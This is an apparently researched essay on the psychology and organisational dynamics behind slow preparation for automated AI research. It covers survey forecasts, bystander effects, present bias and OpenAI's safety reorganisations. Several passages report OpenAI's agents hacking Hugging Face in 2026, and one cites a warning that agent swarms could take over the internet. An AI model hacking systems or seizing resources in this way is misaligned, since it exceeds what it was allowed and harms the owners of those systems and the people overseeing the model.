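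Slow and sceptical first responses to warnings are well documented, but the evidence that normalcy bias explains them is weaker. Normalcy bias has no standard measure comparable to the savings and infection questions, and it overlaps with optimism about one's own chances and with reliance on what other people are doing. The label can also make sensible behaviour look like an error, since someone who phones a neighbour before evacuating is checking a claim that might be false. Researchers usually study people who turned out to be in danger, which makes delays look like mistakes in hindsight.

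Applying the concept to AI requires a further inference, because a flood arrives within hours, while automating AI research may take years. The influence of other people's calm probably transfers best. In a university department where talking about an intelligence explosion marks a person as a crank, people rarely hear colleagues mention it and may take the silence as a sign that there is nothing to discuss. Inside AI companies, where staff regularly discuss recursive self-improvement, the influence of colleagues should work the other way and could make people too sure that it is coming.

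### False alarms

AI has a long record of failed predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, advised against training any more radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. For *How We're Predicting AI, or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. People who have seen the expected date pushed back for decades have a reason to pay less attention to new predictions.

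Researchers call the loss of trust that follows false alarms the "cry wolf" effect, and the evidence for it is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, tornadoes killed an estimated 12–29% more people. But *Crying Wolf* (1998), by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, studied coastal residents after two hurricanes in one summer had missed the area under evacuation orders, and found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on people's later decisions. The results might differ because residents can watch a hurricane on television for days and judge it for themselves, whereas they have to decide at once whether to trust a tornado warning.

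Discounting an unreliable warning is rational up to a point, and a made-up example shows where the point lies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some capability will arrive within three years. A forecaster who would announce it 90% of the time if it were coming, and 60% of the time if it were not, has just announced it. The probability that the forecaster is right is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

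If the forecaster raised false alarms only 10% of the time, the probability would be 50%. A habitual alarmist's warning therefore deserves much less attention, but it still raises the probability slightly above the original 10%. Lowering the estimate below 10% because of a run of bad forecasts would be an error.

How much to discount a new warning should also depend on whether it has the same weakness as the old ones. Simon was extrapolating from early programs that solved puzzles. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic rests on direct access to the company, so Simon's mistake gives little reason to doubt it. His mistake is a stronger reason to doubt forecasts that use such measurements to predict a date for full automation, because they still depend on judgement about what remains to be done. Warnings from an executive whose company gains from excitement about AI, and whose past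 predictions came too early, should be discounted more than METR's estimate or those forecasts.

A warning can be worth acting on even if it is probably wrong. Roughly three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, but going to the basement is still sensible because it takes only a few minutes. Forecasters can also protect their credibility by giving probabilities, since a 20% forecast isn't a false alarm if the event doesn't happen. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants decide when to treat roads against ice. Those who received a probability with the forecast followed the advice more and made better decisions.

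### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

None of the experiments on growth or on warnings tested AI professionals. The largest direct record of their expectations is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The survey is now out of date, and the dates its respondents predicted are far later than those many people at AI companies give today.

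The survey's forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Some respondents forecast when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047. Others forecast when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Their median was 2116, 69 years later, even though machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks.

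One possible reason is that the occupation questions first made respondents think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and name one that would be among the last to be automated. It is easier to think of obstacles to automating a particular job than to automating "every task". The difference is much too large for either median to serve as a planning date, since a manager could accurately cite 2116 to justify waiting or 2047 to justify hurrying. The answers also spread widely. Respondents gave the task milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, and that early possibility may matter more than the median for preparation with a long lead time.

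The same survey gives some evidence that AI researchers had been underestimating the pace. A similar survey a year earlier had produced median forecasts of 2060 for all tasks and 2164 for all occupations, so the dates moved 13 and 48 years closer. The researchers may repeatedly underestimate fast growth, or they may have reasonably revised their forecasts after seeing ChatGPT and its successors. The surveys can't show which explanation is right.

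Later studies used different questions, and their results do not simply continue the shift towards earlier dates. In a survey for the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a report from the main American scientific society for AI, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, however, most of those who addressed the matter expected current trends to be enough for AI to match human AI researchers. The samples differ so much that the contrast may reflect who answered more than any change of opinion.

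### When a lower forecast is not a bias

Many trends that begin exponentially do not stay that way. Teichman and Zamir give the example of an epidemic, which slows as it runs out of people to infect, so its curve is S-shaped. The early part of an S-curve is almost impossible to tell from an exponential. A person might expect AI progress to slow because chips, electricity or good ideas will run short. The experiments on savings and infections can't show whether that expectation is wrong, because their questions specified the growth rate.

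People who are comfortable with exponential curves make mistakes too, often by overestimating how fast change will come. Examples include Henry Adams's law of progress and the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, which predicted faster change than occurred, although its makers work with growth models every day. Understanding exponential growth evidently isn't enough to predict which trends will last.

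Forecasting in short steps can show which kind of disagreement is involved. Someone who thinks automated AI research is decades away can estimate how capable AI will be in four months, then in eight, and so on, as participants in the third Covid-19 study did with infections. If these estimates lead to a much earlier date than the person first gave, the original forecast probably partly reflected straight-line thinking. If the person expects progress to slow, it is useful to discuss what will slow it and how soon anyone could observe the slowdown.

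## Why people who accept a forecast may not act on it

A person can believe that AI may soon automate AI research and still do nothing to prepare. An employee of an AI safety organisation describes something similar in *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* (2026). In 2022 the employee read a well-known essay on why advanced AI could be lethal and found it intellectually convincing, but did little about it because it "didn't feel that real". The risk began to feel real only after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

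Psychologists and economists have several explanations for why people don't act on forecasts they accept. They tested these explanations on students, investors and passers-by, so applying them to AI company staff is mostly an argument by analogy. The direct evidence about staff comes from a few interviews, public statements and personal accounts.

### Bystander inhibition

In Latané and Darley's smoke experiment, only one of the ten students who sat with two unconcerned actors reported the smoke. The other nine stayed for the full six minutes, coughing and waving the fumes away, according to a passage quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*. In a third condition, three ordinary participants sat together without actors. If each had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone (75%), someone would have reported it in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³), but someone did so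 in three of the eight.

*Bystander Apathy*, a post by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the two standard explanations for why bystanders fail to act. One is pluralistic ignorance, in which everyone tries to look calm while checking whether the others are worried, so everyone sees calm people. The other is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because someone else could.

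Darley and Latané's companion experiment tested the effect of responsibility more directly. Each participant sat alone, unable to see how anyone else was reacting, and heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility* reports that 85% of those who thought nobody else was listening went to help, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those in the largest group. Many who didn't help were trembling or sweating when the experimenter came in, so they had not dismissed the emergency. They are a closer match for people who accept a forecast and do nothing than the students in the smoke experiment are, because most of those students had decided there was no fire.

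Recordings of real incidents look more encouraging. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security footage of public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time. This is compatible with the seizure result, because if five people each have a 31% chance of helping and decide independently, there is an 84% chance that at least one will help. One person is enough to break up a fight or raise a concern, but preparing for automated research takes many people, so it matters more if each person is less likely to act.

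Talking also helps bystanders escape pluralistic ignorance, according to a Macmillan psychology textbook. Pluralistic ignorance is therefore probably weak at frontier AI companies, where staff discuss automated research openly. Diffusion of responsibility seems more likely there, because an engineer can assume that the alignment team is dealing with the problem. That is an inference from the seizure experiment, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI company staff.

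### The fire alarm argument

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applies the smoke experiment to AI. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, yet people who ignore smoke will leave when an alarm rings. Yudkowsky concludes that fear of looking foolish holds them back more than doubt about the fire does. An alarm removes that fear by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

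Yudkowsky argues in his essay that there will be no undeniable sign before artificial general intelligence itself arrives, because people can always say that the latest achievement turned out to be easier than it looked. Anyone who waits for such a sign before starting work will therefore start too late. He adds that even inventors can miss how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. The example shows that a confident "fifty years" can be badly wrong, but not how often it is, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said it when flight really was decades away.

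The essay's best evidence about AI researchers comes from a conference panel whose members mostly agreed that general AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. This suggests that the panelists did not base their confidence about the distant future on a detailed model of progress, though this was a single panel and the account is Yudkowsky's own.

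Grace (2021), who also led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, accepts that people hide fear to avoid embarrassment but disputes the rest of the fire alarm argument. Real fire alarms often fail to move people. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though an alarm was also ringing. Societies have also acted on ambiguous evidence without a single decisive event. Concern about the ozone layer and about recombinant DNA began with a few worried scientists and spread through argument. Grace expects concern about AI to grow in the same uneven way, more slowly than it should but without total paralysis.

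Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance, when doing so doesn't make them look afraid, how much smoke should trigger an evacuation, and an institution enforces the rule. On this view, AI lacks an alarm partly because people have failed to build one.

The events of 2026 partly tested both accounts. PJ Media's *Sam Altman's Most Serious Warning About AI Yet. Is It Hype?* (2026) quotes an OpenAI report that called the Hugging Face hack a "warning shot". *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes warning shots, in which an AI system misbehaves, from fire alarms, which are achievements widely accepted as signs that general AI is near. But a warning shot, like a fire alarm, could make it socially safe to act.

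Yudkowsky was right that people would dispute the evidence. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026) describes readers who dismissed the hack as marketing or a result of training a model on science fiction. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objected that the word "rogue" treats software as a person and hides other problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #179 Part 2* that when reporters asked Sam Altman whether the hack had come up in meetings with members of Congress, the answer was "not really". Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within six to twelve months. In September, after that warning, The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) found experts still divided over the likelihood and timing of a catastrophe.

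People did act, however. The employees' statement appeared within days of the first news of the hack, though its organisers may have started work on it earlier. OpenAI's researchers spent much more time on safety afterwards. In May, a journalist avoided the subject because it might seem like scaremongering, but wrote about it that summer in DT Next's *Loss of control*. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to agree immediately on how to pace development.

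This gradual spread fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. The statement may have worked more like an alarm than the hack did, since it made concern public and two large employers endorsed it. But only about 4% of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed by the first evening, according to a count Mowshowitz cites. The count relied on LinkedIn for staff numbers and was taken too early to show how many people were holding back.

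### Psychological distance

Construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, might explain why people can believe a forecast without settling on anything specific to do about it. An event is psychologically distant if it is far away in time or space, happens to other people, or seems unlikely. According to the theory, people think about distant events abstractly, in terms of purposes, and about near ones concretely, in terms of steps. For example, someone might describe reading a book next year as broadening their horizons, but describe reading one tomorrow as turning pages.

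An engineer who expects automated AI research in 2028 might think that the company "will need good oversight", which is too vague to schedule. A more specific task, such as deciding who may halt a training run at night, can be done this week. In *Construal Level and Procrastination* (2008), Sean McCrea and colleagues gave students three weeks to return questionnaires by email. Students prompted to think about the task concretely replied sooner.

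The evidence for the theory is weaker than it once looked. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues (2015) reviewed 267 experiments and found that distance had a reliable, medium-sized effect on abstract thinking. Maximilian Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed that evidence, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and concluded that the review had substantially overestimated the effect. Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić (2014) ran four large replications of work on distance and moral judgement. They found that distance in time had no systematic effect, social distance had the predicted effect, and prompting people to think abstractly had the opposite effect to the one predicted.

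The safety employee's account fits the theory, since the risk began to feel real once something like it had happened. But one person's recollection is weak evidence, and distance does not easily explain inaction among people who work with AI agents every day. Distance seems more likely to affect officials and managers who know the technology through reports.

### Present bias

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to costs and benefits that arrive now. Economists usually describe it with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) made popular. A person values a course of action at

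*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …)

where *u*₀ is the benefit or cost felt now, *u*₁ the one felt a period later, and so on. The factor δ is ordinary patience, which reduces the weight of each further period at a steady rate. The factor β, when it is below 1, reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate.

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to build a test for sabotage by AI agents. The work takes 10 units of effort in the month she does it. The later benefit is worth 14 units if she starts in January and one unit less for each month of delay. Let δ be 1 and β be 0.6.

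| Month | Later benefit of starting now | Value of starting now | Value of planning to start next month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 14 | −10 + 0.6 × 14 = −1.6 | 0.6 × (13 − 10) = 1.8 |
| February | 13 | −2.2 | 1.2 |
| March | 12 | −2.8 | 0.6 |
| April | 11 | −3.4 | 0 |

Each month from January to March, the researcher sincerely plans to start the next month. By May the benefit has fallen to 10 and no longer exceeds the effort. Someone without present bias would have started in January, when the benefit exceeded the effort by 4 units.

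A β of 0.6 is a strong bias. *Working over Time* (2015), by Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger, estimated β at about 0.9 for students scheduling tedious tasks. Even at 0.9, the researcher would put the work off, because starting in January is worth 2.6 and planning to start in February is worth 2.7. In this model, waiting looks better whenever a month's delay loses less than (1 − β)/β times the effort, which here is about 1.1 units. A slight bias can therefore produce a long delay if each month's wait seems to lose little.

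The delay also depends on a mistaken belief that the temptation to put the work off will be weaker next month. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) distinguishes people who foresee their future impatience from people who don't. At a β of 0.9, a researcher who realised that the temptation would be just as strong in February would start in January.

No comparable measurements exist for AI company staff. The model applies best to work that is dull or takes time from something more rewarding, such as documenting a safeguard when an AI system launch is due. Someone who enjoys alignment research has little to gain right away by putting it off.

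### Avoiding unwelcome information

Investors check their accounts less when the news is likely to be bad, which economists call the ostrich effect. Dan Galai and Orly Sade named it in 2006, after finding that Israeli investors accepted lower returns on bank deposits than on government bonds of similar risk. They suggested that investors did this because the deposits had no daily market price to worry about. Nachum Sicherman and colleagues (2016) later found that Americans logged in to their retirement accounts 9.5% less often after the market declined.

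Not all investors follow this pattern. Svetlana Gherzi and colleagues (2014) found that a sample of British investors checked their portfolios more after both gains and losses. Looking less can also be sensible for someone who is saving for retirement and doesn't intend to trade, since the information would upset them without changing what they do.

Platformer offers a similar explanation for the response to the Hugging Face hack, describing the popular dismissals as "invitations to stop thinking about AI". That may be true of some readers, but people also dismiss claims because they think they are false. The available evidence suggests that AI company staff are not simply avoiding the subject, since they talk about it at work and Anthropic let METR examine its acceleration. They could still be avoiding something more specific, such as by putting off a test whose result might delay a release,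 but general conversations about risk would not reveal this.

### Money, identity and a person's own job

Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that favours a conclusion one wants to reach. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can do this only to the extent that they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Such justifications are easy to construct for forecasts about AI, because the evidence is compatible with a wide range of dates.

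*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock et al., 1995) shows how a personal stake can affect the way people read evidence. Pairs of students negotiated a settlement in a lawsuit over a traffic accident. Among pairs who learned which side they would represent before reading the case file, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of pairs who learned it afterward. Both groups read the same file, so knowing their side had apparently changed how the first group read it.

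Employees who own shares in an AI company gain if AI soon does valuable work, so they have a financial incentive to believe in short timelines. They also have an incentive to believe that the company's safeguards are adequate and that slowing down would be a mistake. Pay and equity could therefore lead someone to expect transformative AI soon and still neglect to prepare for it.

Professional identity could make people either more or less concerned about transformative AI. People who have spent years making models more capable have a reason to think that the work is beneficial. Academics who can't afford to train frontier models may prefer to believe that progress needs a new idea. Safety researchers become more important if AI is both near and dangerous, so they have a reason to believe that it is.

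Researchers who might lose their jobs to AI have a motive to believe that their part of the work will be automated last. Some of the people Field and colleagues interviewed expected that choosing what to study would be harder for AI than carrying out the research. That belief is comfortable for a senior researcher, but it may also be correct, since it fits agents' weak results on open-ended research so far.

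Anthropic's research staff probably overestimated how much AI had raised their output. Financial interest may not be the reason, since people without shares in AI companies make similar errors. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

Equity clearly doesn't determine what everyone thinks. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Staff who speak publicly are unusual, however, so these cases are weak evidence of what their colleagues think.

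### Believing the forecast and seeing nothing useful to do

Inaction can also follow from a sound calculation. The value of a person's effort is roughly

*p* × *q* × *B* − *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger arrives, *q* the chance that this person's work would then prevent the harm, *B* the value of preventing it and *C* the cost of the work. Someone can put *p* at 90% and still have no reason to act if *q* is close to zero. An engineer with no training in alignment may reasonably leave it to colleagues who have some. The same calculation applies to companies. Axios describes a shared view among AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary but that no single laboratory can afford to brake alone.

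Silence is even weaker evidence of bias than inaction. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reports that current and former employees of the two companies said in 2024 that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns outside their companies. Others may do a great deal inside a company without commenting in public.

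The belief that nothing can be done yet is also comfortable, and Yudkowsky suggests a way to test it. If astronomers knew that aliens would land in thirty years, a government that planned to wait should be able to produce a schedule of what it would do and when each task had to begin. A government without such a schedule would just be procrastinating. Yudkowsky also recommends spending two hours seriously looking for useful work before deciding there is none. It is fair to ask the people who set a company's priorities for a schedule, but asking every employee for one would be excessive. These leaders can no longer plausibly say that no useful work exists, though an individual may still have no useful part in it.

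Researchers could tell these explanations apart by observing what changes people's behaviour. If the cause is present bias, people should keep postponing the date they plan to start. If responsibility is diffuse, they should do more when a manager makes them personally responsible. If they have judged that their effort wouldn't matter, they should switch jobs when offered one where it would. OpenAI increased its safety work partly by transferring researchers from other teams, which suggests that some people who could have done the work earlier were waiting for the company to assign it.

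## Why organisations postpone the work, and what AI companies have done

If some researchers start safety work only when their company assigns it, part of the delay must come from how companies allocate people, money and computing power. Management scholars and sociologists have studied why organisations neglect problems that their own staff can see coming, but their best-known cases come from factories, NASA and airport security. Most of the evidence about AI companies is journalism, much of it based on accounts from anonymous former employees. This reporting covers OpenAI far more than its rivals, but the shortage of stories about Google DeepMind or Meta doesn't show that either is better prepared.

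### Prevention that earns no credit

In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened* (2001), MIT management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman argue that a team's output depends on the hours it works and on the capability of its process, such as the state of its machines or the quality of its designs. Time spent on improvement raises capability only after a delay, and neglected capability declines slowly. A manager who is behind target can therefore raise output immediately by cutting improvement work, and the damage appears later.

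A hypothetical example shows how tempting this is. A team works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them on prevention, which keeps its capability steady at one unit of output per hour, so it produces 30 units a week. If it drops prevention, output rises to 40. Suppose capability then falls by 5% a month. Weekly output stays above 30 for six months, and the total after a year is still higher than it would have been with prevention. A manager judged on that total would look right to have cut prevention, although by the twelfth month the team is producing only about 23 units a week. Going back to 10 hours of prevention would at first reduce that to about 17.

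Repenning and Sterman call this position a capability trap. A team caught in it spends more and more time fixing faults that prevention would have avoided. The people who fix them get credit because everyone can see the faults. When managers apply pressure and output rises, they may also wrongly conclude that people had been slacking.

Their *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (2002) compares two programmes at one division of a large American manufacturer. One greatly shortened manufacturing time, while the other, meant to improve product development, achieved little. Under the second programme, engineers were supposed to document their designs in a shared library so that later projects could reuse them, but this didn't help anyone meet a current deadline, and they mostly left it undone.

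### The 20% computing pledge

OpenAI's Superalignment team did the kind of work that this theory predicts a busy company will neglect. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about six people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to this. The team had to compete for computing power in the company's quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

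The team did publish experiments in December 2023 on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic gave its agents the same problem in 2026. One of Kahn's sources said a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI closed the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

A second figure comes from a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes. Four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1–2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of that was on the oldest chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was reserving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

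Comparing 1–2% with 20% exaggerates the shortfall, because the percentages refer to different totals. OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, and its supply was presumably growing. It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread the amount over four years. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether to expect 20% a year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. If OpenAI meant 5% a year and its supply doubled annually, the team's share of the total would have been 5% in the first year, 2.5% in the second and about 0.6% in the fourth.

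On the loosest reading of its promise, OpenAI may not yet have broken it when it closed the team after ten months, but a conversation reported in the New Yorker article makes that reading hard to accept. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. She would have had little reason to say that if OpenAI had meant 5% a year, or even less at the start.

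The case fits Repenning and Sterman's account fairly well. After resigning, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and the team's research had no launch date that would have given it priority in a quarterly budget. But internal politics could also explain much of what happened. Sutskever had voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, and Kahn's sources said that with Sutskever gone, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its chips. Five of them said the shortage grew worse after the vote, while another said it had existed from the start.

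Leike also told the New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If leaders made it mainly to keep researchers from leaving, they may never have planned to carry it out, in which case daily pressure would not explain why they didn't.

OpenAI's rapid expansion of safety work after its agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also resembles firefighting, but a company learning from a serious mistake would do the same. The difference would show once the incident is no longer news, because a firefighting company would then move the people back to their previous work.

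### Exploitation and exploration

Organisations can neglect work for the distant future even when nobody is overloaded. James March, an organisation theorist, explained why in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). Exploitation means refining and using what an organisation already knows, and exploration means searching for what it doesn't. Exploitation produces results sooner and more reliably, and it is easier to see who deserves credit for them. An organisation that does more of what recently worked gets better at it, which makes other work look like a poor use of time.

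March tested part of this in a computer simulation. The organisation and its employees held beliefs about a reality that none of them could see. Employees gradually adopted the organisation's beliefs, while the organisation learned from employees whose beliefs were more accurate than its own. When employees conformed quickly, everyone soon agreed, and learning stopped while some of the shared beliefs were still wrong. Slower conformity led to more accurate beliefs, as did a moderate flow of newcomers in some conditions. The newcomers knew less on average but had not yet adopted the shared errors. The simulation shows that conformity can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in a real company.

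Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, says in Goldman (2024), *Exodus at OpenAI*, that majority opinion and incentives determine which views count as reasonable inside a company. He therefore finds it unsurprising that each company concludes that humanity would benefit if that company won the race. By his count, the number of OpenAI staff working on the safety of future, more general AI fell from about 30 to 16 in 2024.

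That estimate comes from one critic, Kokotajlo, and leaves out staff who worked on the safety of existing models. Some of the Superalignment researchers who stayed moved to similar projects in other teams. Departures reduce the variety of opinion only if the replacements think like the remaining staff, and his figures don't cover replacements.

Capability research and safety research each include both exploration and exploitation. Inventing a new training method is exploratory, for example, while running a standard set of safety tests before a launch is exploitation. March's theory predicts a shift within safety work, away from open-ended research on future systems and towards testing current ones.

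OpenAI's leaders announced a shift of that kind in May 2024. In their reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, emphasised testing models in development much more than theoretical methods for controlling later ones, according to Kahn. There is a reasonable argument for this approach, since researchers can check ideas against a model that exists. Altman and Brockman also wrote that it would be acceptable for safety requirements to delay releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). In 2026 Altman told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", a remark that Tech Brew called vague.

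### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI has changed the structure or leadership of its safety work at least six times since May 2024. Several changes involved its Preparedness team, which it created in December 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* covers the team's early leadership changes, and *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the July 2026 merger of safety into research.

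| Date | Change | Who took over the work |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI closes the Superalignment team | Other research teams |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, head of Preparedness, moves to another job in the company | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela |
| April 2025 | News emerges that Candela has left the post to become an intern on a healthcare project | Several teams, with a Safety Advisory Group in charge of governance |
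| February 2026 | News emerges that OpenAI has closed the Mission Alignment team | Its seven members join other teams |
| Early July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems, is leaving as safety and research merge | Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice-president of research and safety |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI reportedly closes the Preparedness team, which the company denies | Specialists who report to Saachi Jain, head of safety |

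The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is the weakest evidence of postponed safety work. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says that OpenAI created the team in 2024 to promote its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, presents the closure as part of a wider effort to spread safety and mission work across the company. The team was small and its benefits were distant and hard to measure, so March would expect a company to cut it. But promoting a mission is different from building safeguards, and no one has shown that the closure left a technical task undone.

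The Preparedness case matters more, though some of the facts are disputed. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had closed the team a few weeks after the Hugging Face hack. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report, and Constantin linked the streamlining to OpenAI's planned public share sale. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reporting to Jain.

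Both sides agree that different specialists now handle each risk. Constantin objected in the original article that no single team could see all the risks together any longer, while OpenAI's reply implies that Jain can. Whether Jain has the time and authority to combine the specialists' findings matters more than what the arrangement is called, but outsiders cannot tell.

Frequent reorganisation could itself delay long projects, because a new head has to learn the job and may change the plan. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that some employees see the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability. It also lists a chief revenue officer and a chief operating officer among the recent departures. The turnover therefore extended beyond safety, and may reflect general instability at the company more than a low regard for preparation.

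### Separate safety teams and shared responsibility

OpenAI has defended several of these changes by saying that safety work belongs throughout the company. When it closed Superalignment, it described the move as "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes took this argument seriously but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work alongside the people building a model learn about its faults earlier and may be able to change its design instead of objecting afterwards.

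The newsletter Hyperdimensional argues that integration is the only coherent way to make a complex system safe. A reader replied that NASA had a safety team before the Challenger accident and ignored it, which shows the danger of ignoring such a team but not that a company is safer without one. The newsletter's author answered that companies should still employ safety staff.

Integration suits some kinds of preparation better than others. A product team has a reason to fix a fault that will embarrass it next month. It has much less reason to study how people could supervise a model two generations away, or to recommend stopping its own launch. The theories of March and of Repenning and Sterman both predict that such work will suffer once it shares a budget and a manager with work that produces results sooner.

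Shared responsibility also makes safety work hard to count. In March 2026, the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) gave "a rough estimate" of safety staffing. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

The count comes without a definition of a safety role, so it may or may not include people who write policy or moderate content. It presumably leaves out engineers who spend part of their time on safeguards, while all other employees count towards the total, which lowers the percentage. The average also covers companies that differ widely, from OpenAI with about 200 safety staff to xAI with a reported two or three. Even if the true share were twice as large, safety would still be a small part of these companies'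 staffing. But a small share could result from any of the mechanisms researchers have proposed, or from a considered judgement that more people would not help yet.

Counting publications has similar problems. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke used a language model to classify 378 research outputs from three companies by their titles. The estimated share of safety research was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that the analysis missed a separate site where Anthropic publishes alignment research. They added that companies rarely publish the research that improves their best models, so nobody can work out the real proportion from public lists.

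### The normalisation of deviance

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings had failed in the cold to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. After years of studying records and interviews, the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the common view that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to a schedule (*The Challenger Launch Decision*, 1996).

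Hot gas had first damaged one of the rings in 1981, although the design did not allow for any such damage. Engineers analysed the damage, concluded that the safety margin was sufficient and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The shuttle kept returning safely. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

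The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their incomplete data, and Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers. Most people involved had followed the procedures. Schedule pressure also mattered in Vaughan's account, but mainly because it shaped what everyone had come to see as normal.

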